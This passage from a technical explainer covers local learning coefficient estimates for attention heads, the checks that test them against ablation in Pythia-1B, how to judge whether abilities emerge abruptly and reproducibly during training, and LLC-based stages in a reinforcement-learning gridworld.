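Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator, from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), instead displaces the weights at random, favouring displacements that keep the loss low, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\bigr)$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $w$ is a displaced version of it and $n$ is the number of data samples. The product $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the average loss rises by 0.012, the estimate is 12.

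Multiplying the average rise in loss by $n\beta$ converts it into a measure of how many directions are constrained. Suppose the loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}\mu u^2$ for a displacement $u$ in some direction, where $\mu$ is the curvature. The sampled displacements then have variance $1/(n\beta\mu)$, so the average rise in loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The curvature cancels because the sampled displacements are smaller in steep directions and larger in shallow ones. An estimate of 12 therefore corresponds to about 24 constrained directions.

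The displacements usually come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint and compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data.
2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull them slightly back towards the checkpoint.
4. Add a small random number to each weight and record the loss.
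5. Repeat, then average the recorded losses over the run and over several independent runs, called chains.

If $u$ is the displacement so far, one update is

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\eta}{2}\bigl(n\beta\,\nabla L + \gamma u\bigr) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull back and $\xi$ is random noise. For a single head, the algorithm updates only that head's weights.

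The pull keeps the samples local, but it also affects the answer. Once the sampling has settled, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

The first study of individual heads used $n\beta$ = 30 and $\gamma$ = 200. With these settings, a direction with curvature 100 contributes 0.47 to the estimate, and one with curvature 1 contributes about 0.07. The estimate gives more weight to directions with higher curvature, and its value depends on the settings, so researchers can only compare estimates made with the same ones.

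### Heads of one type follow similar curves

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced the refined versions in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and used them to measure all 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups that largely matched their functions, which the researchers had identified separately. The heads included previous-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens.

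In the second layer, multigram heads with higher LLCs had memorised more sequences, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low LLCs. That fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a head's weights.

With only eight curves per layer, the clustering is modest evidence. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and standard clustering scores didn't work well on so few curves. The better evidence is that groups fitted to one training run also sorted the heads of three other runs by type, with a few mistakes.

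Wang, Hoogland and colleagues learned more about individual heads by measuring LLCs on different data. At the end of training, the two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7 (counting layers from zero), had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but L1H6's was clearly higher on code from GitHub. The researchers predicted that L1H6 specialised in repetitions that are common in code. When they ablated each head, the tokens whose loss rose most for L1H6 involved more punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves on code also suggested that L1H6 formed several thousand steps after L1H7, and ablations at successive checkpoints supported this.

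They also found a new circuit. To measure how much each head contributed to predicting simple sequences, they computed its LLC on the outputs of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only these sequences. During the third stage, this LLC began to fall in the first-layer multigram heads while it rose in second-layer heads. They guessed that the first-layer heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting the second layer.

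One of those heads, L0H7, helped complete words such as "transformation" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it mostly helped close brackets. A second-layer head, L1H5, specialised in the same task. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used path patching to remove only what the first-layer multigram heads sent to L1H5. Loss on nested brackets rose, which established that the heads worked together. The effect appeared at about the time the LLC curves had suggested, so in this case the curves were a guide to where to look.

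Other measures might have led to some of the same findings. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions, also changed at several stage boundaries, although its curves were noisier. Resample ablation put the heads in nearly the same final order as the LLC, and it showed more clearly that one first-layer head behaved unusually for much of training.

### Solutions that the network later abandons

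A network can learn one strategy and later drop it, as Singh and colleagues saw with in-context learning. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the LLC to suggest why. Each sequence gives the transformer examples of a hidden linear rule to apply to a new input. The transformer can use a general method that works for any rule or specialise in the limited set of rules in its training data. With a moderate number of training rules, the networks first behaved like the general method and later specialised.

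Their explanation borrows a result from Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ data samples, the solution with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

is the most probable one. The first term penalises loss and the second penalises complexity. Suppose the specialised solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 20. With 10,000 samples, its advantage in loss is worth 100 and its extra complexity costs 184, so the general solution wins. With 50,000 samples, the advantage is worth 500 and the cost is only 216, so the specialised solution wins.

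The LLC estimates fitted this account. But ordinary training isn't Bayesian sampling, so the formula is only an analogy for what happens during training. The account also implies that a rising LLC doesn't necessarily mean the network is becoming more capable in general, because it may be losing a method that works on unfamiliar problems.

### Which data a head responds to

The samples that produce an LLC can also show which tokens a head is involved in predicting. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call their measure a susceptibility, after the term in physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside field. Here the "field" is a small change in the data, such as adding more code or giving one token more weight. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, it is

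$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\bigr)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in average loss when the sampling displaces the head's weights, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss.

Suppose three displacements of a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The increase for the token exceeds the average increase by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance between this excess and the average increase is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Baker and colleagues take negative values to mean that the head promotes the token and positive values to mean that it suppresses the token. Before interpreting the values, they subtract each head's average over tokens, so a positive value may mean only that the head promotes this token less than most others.

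Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the same 3-million-parameter model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and applied principal component analysis to each layer. In all four training runs, the second component separated the induction circuit, including the heads that feed into it, from the other heads. The method used no information about which heads belonged together.

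The component that picked out the induction circuit explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The first component explained 95% and 99%. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly reflected whether a token starts or ends a word. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effects of ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation gives the susceptibilities little direct support.

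By late 2026, researchers had applied LLC estimates and susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' outputs. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that nobody had compared such estimates with an independently identified mechanism at this scale, and they do so in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

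### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues asked whether the components that carry out a computation are also the ones whose weights that computation constrains most. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, at all 154 of its public checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of four types, as in the Dyck languages. The finished model gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

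They first identified a circuit without using the LLC. Ablation, probes and path patching pointed to 26 components that encode the brackets, track which ones are still open, read the required type and write the answer. To test this, they removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the components that write them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

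### Samples that leave the neighbourhood

The LLC describes the shape of the loss near a checkpoint, so the samples used to estimate it have to stay near that checkpoint. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the model's predictions hardly change, for example by no more than 2 percentage points in accuracy. When they ran SGLD with the standard settings, none of the 48 chains ended inside the region.

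The noise causes this by moving each weight by roughly $\sqrt{\eta s}$ over $s$ steps. With a step size of $\eta = 0.00001$ and 160 steps, that is $\sqrt{0.0016} = 0.04$, about three times the typical size of a weight in this model. With a step size ten times larger, the weights moved by about seven times their typical size.

In a broader sweep with a weaker pull, the loss of the finished model rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56 during sampling, close to the 10.83 of a model that gives every token the same probability. Under the standard settings with the smaller step size, the gradient steps instead lowered the loss on the test batch. The LLC estimates were then negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC can't be negative.

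Strengthening the pull enough to keep the weights close would take a $\gamma$ of about 700,000 instead of the standard 100, and at that strength the loss hardly influences the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random displacements directly and used only those that stayed inside the region. They did not repeat the SGLD check on the two-layer model from the earlier studies, so it is unclear how far that model's samples strayed.

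### What remains is mostly curvature

Inside the region, the loss has a simple shape. Let $D(u)$ be the average KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those after a displacement $u$ of one component. For small displacements,

$$D(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} F u$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which describes how steeply the divergence rises in each direction. Its trace is the total curvature over all directions. If $A$ is half the trace and $r$ is the size of a random displacement relative to the typical weight, $D$ is about $r^2A$ on average. For L7H4, one of the heads in the circuit, $A$ was 0.050 at the end of training. A random displacement of a tenth of the typical weight therefore gives an average $D$ of about 0.01 × 0.050 = 0.0005.

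At the settings Ji and colleagues used to rank the finished model's components, the LLC estimate was almost exactly proportional to this trace. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, so the LLC provided practically no information beyond the curvature.

As $n\beta$ increases, the estimate behaves more like a count of constrained directions, and in theory it should eventually level off at the LLC. In Pythia-1B it kept growing over the range tested, because the curvatures run from large to tiny without a gap. Over part of that range, each tenfold increase in $n\beta$ multiplied the estimate by about four. A single LLC reported for a head in such a model therefore depends on the $n\beta$ chosen.

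### Do the curves follow a component's role?

For each component, Ji and colleagues compared the change in curvature from one checkpoint to the next with the change in the effect of zero ablation. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The rank correlation had a median of 0.51 across components and was positive for 97% of them.

The apparent agreement could arise simply because the whole model changes together. To check, they compared each component's curvature with the median ablation effect across all components. The correlation was 0.50.

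| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Curvature carried some information about individual components. Pairing a component's curvature with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26, compared with 0.51 for its own effect, and 82% of components matched their own effect better than the typical mismatch. Most of the 0.51 still reflects a trend shared across components.

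The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component, but its correlation with ablation was only 0.09 for components inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. This is because circuit components grew more important mainly along directions that the loss already constrained, and the formula for the estimate hardly registers further increases in curvature along strongly constrained directions. For example, if such a direction contributes 0.495 to the count, doubling its curvature raises its contribution only to 0.4975.

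The last measure in the table did best, but it is close to a mild ablation itself, since it shows how the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. After Ji and colleagues controlled for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation.

They also built hybrid models for 33 components to find which weights change a component's curvature. Each hybrid took the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the rest of the model from different checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes, earlier layers for 35%, and the rest of the model, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, curvature rose because the components' inputs changed, while changes to their own weights would have lowered it. A head's curvature can therefore rise when its own weights have hardly changed.

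Measuring curvature head by head can miss the joint effect of redundant heads, as can ablating them one at a time. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together lowered the score gap between correct and incorrect brackets by 2.80, while the drops from ablating each head separately added up to 0.08. Changes in the heads' summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects on the predictions, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing the whole group.

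Ji and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a network's output is $a + b - ab$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. With either weight fixed at 1, varying the other has no effect, so each weight has an LLC of 0 even though the pair has an LLC of 1/2.

Measuring pairs of components helped only a little. A measure of how one component changes the network's response to another correlated at about 0.16 with their interaction when both were ablated, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

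On the finished model, the LLC and ablation ranked components in roughly the same order, with a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.51 among attention heads alone. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16 overall and −0.18 among heads. An LLC measured on a clean synthetic task may therefore be a poor indicator of which heads matter in ordinary use.

### Which readings of an LLC curve survive

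A bend in the curve is still a good reason to compare the checkpoints on either side, as Hoogland and colleagues did. Comparing two heads on the same data, or one head on two kinds of data, can also suggest what a head specialises in. Ablation or patching has confirmed predictions from both uses, but only in small transformers.

The value of an estimate is much harder to interpret. In a large model, it doesn't give a definite count of constrained directions. A rise in one head's curve also doesn't show that the head is acquiring a function, since the whole model may be changing or the head may be receiving new inputs. Researchers can guard against this mistake by comparing the curve with the median over all components and measuring how far the sampling moves the weights. They should also plot the Fisher trace to see whether the LLC adds any information beyond it.

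The LLC is meant to measure complexity rather than importance, so weak agreement with ablation doesn't refute the theory. Suppose a weight of 1 produces an output with mean $s$ and unit variance. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero $s$, but removing the weight has an effect of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s$ = 0.1 and 50 for $s$ = 10. An LLC curve therefore can't replace ablation for finding out when a head began to matter.

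Wang, Hoogland and colleagues can also argue that the Pythia study by Ji and colleagues didn't test their main claim about heads. They warned that the absolute values they measured might be inaccurate, and relied on the order of the heads and the shape of the curves. Ji and colleagues didn't examine whether heads with similar roles in Pythia-1B have similarly shaped curves, and they studied only one model on one synthetic task that it had only partly learned.

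The poor result on natural text is also open to challenge. It rests on 177 brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic data, and the researchers hadn't identified a circuit for natural text. When they displaced all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text and from 0.64 to 0.86 on the synthetic task. The higher correlations help the case for the LLC, but they also show that these estimates depend on the units in which researchers measure the weights, even though the theoretical LLC doesn't.

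Samples that stray far from the checkpoint may still contain useful information. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD estimates correlated with how well a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after adjustments, higher than for any of the strictly local measures. Between neighbouring checkpoints it dropped to 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow development of this information but did not show when it changed.

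## Checking conclusions drawn from a training run

Suppose a researcher follows a training run and concludes that a certain head formed at step 6,000 and gave the model the ability to continue repeated text. The jump in ability might come from how the researcher scored it, or it might not happen in another run. The head might have formed at the same time as the ability without causing it. Or the whole network might have been changing at that point, so almost any head would have seemed to match the change in ability.

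### Is the jump real?

An exact-match score counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 10 tokens | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Exact match, 30 tokens | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

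Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the ten-token score grows more than fivefold and the 30-token score stays near zero for most of the range. An agent's tool call can show the same pattern, since one wrong token may make it fail. A pass mark exaggerates the change even more. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score grows smoothly, but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

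*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of such metrics. According to Quanta Magazine, the number of digits the models got right on addition problems rose gradually with model size. The paper's argument is about models of different sizes, but it applies equally to checkpoints from a single training run.

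Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on multiple-choice exams by the probability of the correct answer and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both still improved abruptly once the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match on addition with the largest loss on any single token, and models trained from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters.

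The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. Under that rule, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size do not count as emergent.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within training runs of Pythia models. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Although probability is continuous, it can make a steady change look sudden. If the correct token has one rival and its lead in pre-softmax score rises evenly through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, its probability goes through 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The score difference is therefore worth plotting as well.

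The spacing of checkpoints limits how well we can tell whether a change happened sharply. After step 1,000, Pythia has one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a change that takes 800 steps can look the same as one that takes ten. Baherwani and colleagues date each ability to the midpoint between two checkpoints, so the date can be off by up to 500 steps.

Smoothing can distort the timing too. Suppose a head's score is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 at six checkpoints. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 for the middle four, so the curve starts to rise one checkpoint early. If the researcher smooths the head's score but not the ability's, the head will seem to change first even if the two changed together.

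A fixed rule for dating changes helps. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the point where a curve $f$ bends upwards most:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

For the values 10, 10, 12, 40 and 45 at evenly spaced checkpoints, the rule picks the third, where the increase goes from 2 to 28. The rule picks a point even on a smooth curve, so the bend at the chosen point should be much larger than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also used continuous scores and put the size of the weights on the horizontal axis instead of training steps, and their jumps remained.

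### Does it happen in other runs?

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find out how much training varies. Each version had different starting weights and differently composed batches of data. Including the original models, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints.

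Training followed much the same broad course in all the runs. Performance began to improve at around step 1,000, and probes for grammar and meaning mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. Individual answers varied far more between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement peaked at a κ of about 0.7 and then settled near 0.5. On four-option questions where two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree 62.5% of the time.

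Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had spikes in their loss. If that rate held for all runs, someone who trained only one model would have a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier without knowing it.

The timing of a particular ability can also vary a lot. Baherwani and colleagues tested all fifty runs on a repetition task. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

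Heads vary in location too. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), previous-token heads formed at about the same time across seeds, near step 1,000, but in different places. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in middle layers differed most between runs, and that unstable heads in deeper layers mattered more than others in the same layer. Training with weight decay made heads more stable. A researcher looking for the same head in a second run should search by function, because head 3 of layer 5 may do something else there.

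The number of runs needed depends on the claim. A stage that appears in three out of three runs could still be missing from up to 63% of all runs, since a stage that occurs in only 37% of runs would appear in all three with probability 0.37³, or 5%. That upper limit falls to 45% for five out of five runs, as in Hoogland and colleagues' study of a two-layer model, and to 26% for ten out of ten.

A single training run supports only claims about that run. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for claiming that one stage follows another, because if both orders were equally likely, all five runs would show the order predicted in advance only about 3% of the time. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for claims about how often a stage occurs or how much its timing varies.

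### Did the head cause the ability?

Ablating a head after training can show that the finished model depends on it for some ability, but the model might have acquired that ability without the head. A structure may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. *Position* (2026) cites neurons that respond to a single output class, which once looked like a promising way to understand networks but turned out to be a remnant of early training. Researchers have to intervene in training to test whether an ability depends on a structure forming.

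*What needs to go right for an induction head?* gives the clearest example of holding part of a network fixed. The researchers held chosen activations in the label-copying network at their ideal values from the first step of training, a method they call clamping, and watched how the rest of the network learned.

The method relies on how parts of a circuit delay each other's learning. Suppose the output is the product $abc$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, this factor is about 0.01, so $a$ hardly changes until $b$ and $c$ have grown. If $b$ and $c$ are instead held at 1, the factor starts at 0.9. Training all three together can therefore produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop, even though each would improve smoothly if trained alone.

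In the real network, the researchers kept one induction head and clamped different steps of the circuit:

| Held fixed | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | A similar jump |
| Attending to the previous token and copying it forward | A sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
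| Copying the previous token forward, and copying the label | Almost smooth |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts had to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. When the data contained more possible labels, copying took longer to learn, which delayed the jump, although researchers had usually assumed that copying was easy. The extra labels did not slow matching, which instead took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image. The training step at which a head forms can therefore depend on the data as much as on the head.

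The researchers also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. Whichever head they left on, the network still learned the task, but later. Head 3 was the first to form in the ordinary run and could reach 98% accuracy alone, so it's fair to say that head 3 gave the model this ability in that run, although the model didn't need head 3 to acquire it.

Clamping gives the network a perfect component before it could have learned one, so the remaining parts develop in unusual conditions. The network and its task were also tiny.

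Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. This structure formed abruptly at around step 20,000 of training, and the model's grammar improved abruptly soon afterwards. Across random seeds, however, models with more of the structure were not better at language modelling, which gave reason to doubt that the structure mattered.

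The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so random guessing would score 0.50.

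| Training | Loss on missing words | Language-understanding tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure removed the abrupt improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on the structure. But the model still scored well above chance on grammar, so it had learned some grammar another way. Promoting the structure didn't help grammar and made the model worse overall.

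Brief suppression of the structure slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the suppressed models began to learn at around step 6,000. Releasing the suppression during that change produced the worst models, and when it was released later, the structure never formed properly. An intervention's effect can thus depend heavily on its timing, so testing only one start and end point may be misleading.

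The penalty also made it harder for the model to use related words for any purpose. Some of the damage may come from this rather than from the loss of specialised heads. Penalising attention to the same number of unrelated words would be a useful control.

Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and gave its heads the attention patterns they would have at the next checkpoint. They left everything else unchanged, including the value vectors. They ranked heads by how much patching each one this way raised the probability of the correct token, then patched up to 16 at once. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, so the earlier model could already use the right pattern but couldn't yet produce it.

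The result doesn't show that only those heads had to change, because an attention pattern that points to the right token already depends on how the model found that token, including what earlier layers computed. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the output they wanted to explain, so some of the success comes from selection.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence, though they used artificial tasks. In one, a network had to predict each cell of a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct cells, it learned almost at once, after a plateau of about 100 steps regardless of row length.

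### Did everything change at once?

Most published training histories show two curves changing together but include no intervention. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures as evidence of a real reorganisation. The jumps are a good argument against a metric artefact, but they make it harder to link the ability to one head, because other parts of the model may have changed too.

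Comparing the match with random pairings can separate the two:

1. Calculate the change in each curve from one checkpoint to the next. Two curves that both rise steadily will correlate whatever they measure.
2. Correlate the head's changes with the ability's.
3. Repeat this with randomly chosen other heads, and with the median over all heads.
4. Correlate the original head with unrelated abilities.

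If the head's correlation with the ability is 0.80 and a typical other head's is 0.78, the correlation is almost no evidence about this head in particular. If other heads' correlations are about 0.20, a shared trend can't explain most of the 0.80. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison, using random pairings, to check their curvature measurements in Pythia-1B.

The random heads should be comparable. When Ji and colleagues studied pairs of components, they matched each control pair on component type and the number of layers between the components. The control group should exclude heads that have the same function as the original head, since their curves should also match.

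Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so 150 checkpoints provide far less information than 150 independent measurements. Ji and colleagues accounted for this by resampling blocks of 16 consecutive checkpoints when they calculated uncertainty. They also repeated their measurements on new inputs, which rules out a fluke of the test data, but the results could still be a fluke of the training run.

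### What to save during training

Anyone can calculate a new score on an old checkpoint, but not on one that nobody saved. A run that is meant to support claims about heads should keep:

- **Closely spaced checkpoints around expected changes.** Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, just before many of its heads form. One solution is to save often, delete most checkpoints after a while, and keep all of them whenever a tracked score moves quickly.
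- **The optimiser's state and the random-number state** at some checkpoints. Without them, researchers can't restart the run from that point and change one thing.
- **The exact data order**, with separate seeds for the data and the starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for every run, but they varied both sources of randomness together, so their runs can't fully separate the two.
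- **The log-probability of every token in a fixed test set**, so that later researchers can apply a different metric.
- **Scores for every head**, including those that seem uninteresting, because random pairings need them.
- **A log of training events**, such as changes in the learning rate and spikes in the loss, which can alter many heads at once.

Checkpoint storage is manageable for small models. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter model takes up 0.82 gigabytes, so 154 of them need about 126 gigabytes. A restartable checkpoint with the common Adam optimiser needs about 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 gigabytes, so it makes sense to save the full state less often.

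## Training dynamics of agents that learn from reward

An agent that learns from reward produces its own training data by acting. If a researcher repeatedly measures an attention head on the agent's latest episodes and the result changes, the difference could come from the weights, the episodes, or both.

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the latest frame of a game when an enemy is in view, and 10% when none is. Early in training the agent rarely gets past the first room, and enemies appear in 10% of its frames. Later, enemies appear in 60%. The head's average attention to the latest frame rises from 0.17 to 0.52, even if no weight in the network has changed.

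The remedy is to save a fixed set of states and run every checkpoint on it. The set should include states from early, middle and late in training, and some that the agent never reached. Running the old checkpoint on the new episodes also helps. In the example, the old checkpoint would score 0.52 on them too, which would show that the data caused the rise.

Measures of reward need a different correction, because the reward depends on whole episodes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, weight each old episode by how many times as likely the new agent is to produce it as the old one. If the old agent took an episode's two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the new one would take them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the episode gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. The environment's probabilities cancel out,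 so the calculation doesn't require them. The correction fails if the new agent takes actions that the old one never tried.

### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues used this standard correction, called importance sampling, in a theory of how reward shapes training. They tested the theory in an 11 × 11 grid, where a mouse moves one square at a time to reach a piece of cheese. If it arrives after $T$ steps, it earns $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The cheese is at a random location with probability $\alpha$ and in the top-left corner otherwise.

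With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\gamma$ = 0.98, training typically went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a direct route to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The policy stayed almost the same for long periods and then changed quickly. The room has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could compare the agent's action probabilities with those of each phase in every state and calculate its regret exactly. Regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the agent's expected reward. At each transition, regret dropped sharply while the local learning coefficient (LLC) rose. Across 25 training runs, the LLC estimate averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

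The phases depended on how often the cheese was away from the corner. If it was always in the corner, the agent learned to go there and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. If it was always at a random location, the agent had no reason to favour the corner, and the first two phases didn't appear. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of 12 settings between these extremes and fitted a formula for the number of training steps before the second phase:

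$$\text{steps} \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.98, this gives about 850 steps for $\alpha$ = 0.4 and about 990 for $\alpha$ = 0.6. Elliott and colleagues point out that a higher $\alpha$ also increases what the agent could gain by leaving the first phase. The size of the possible gain therefore doesn't by itself determine how soon the change comes.

The discount factor matters because the first policy wastes moves. Once the mouse is against the top wall, half of its moves do nothing. If it takes 15 steps to reach the corner instead of 10, that reduces the reward by 0.08 with $\gamma$ = 0.98 but only by 0.045 with $\gamma$ = 0.99, so the agent gains less by improving when $\gamma$ is higher. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\alpha$ = 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped the second phase.

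In the third phase, the LLC estimate fell slowly in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues take this to mean that training was simplifying how the network represented the policy. If so, tests of the network's behaviour would not have revealed the change.

The method may make the early phases look simpler than they are, because regret, unlike the loss of a language model, has a ceiling. Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that randomly displacing the weights raised the regret by about 0.33 on average, in a task where an episode earns at most 1. A policy that already misses the cheese in many episodes has less room to get worse. Elliott and colleagues say they tried to avoid samples that perform no better than a generic policy. The ceiling can't explain the slow fall in the third phase, because the regret was almost constant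 by then.

The agent is a convolutional network, which processes images with small filters and has no attention heads, so the study provides no evidence about how heads form. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating the LLC separately for parts of an agent, as others have done for heads in language models.

### When a better policy wins

The theory explains why a worse policy might come first. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ episodes and prefers the policy with the lowest value of

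$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ the LLC. This is the formula that Carroll and colleagues used for transformers that could abandon a general solution, with regret in place of loss.

Let the simple policy have regret $G_1$ and LLC $\lambda_1$, and the complex one $G_2$ and $\lambda_2$. The learner is indifferent between them when

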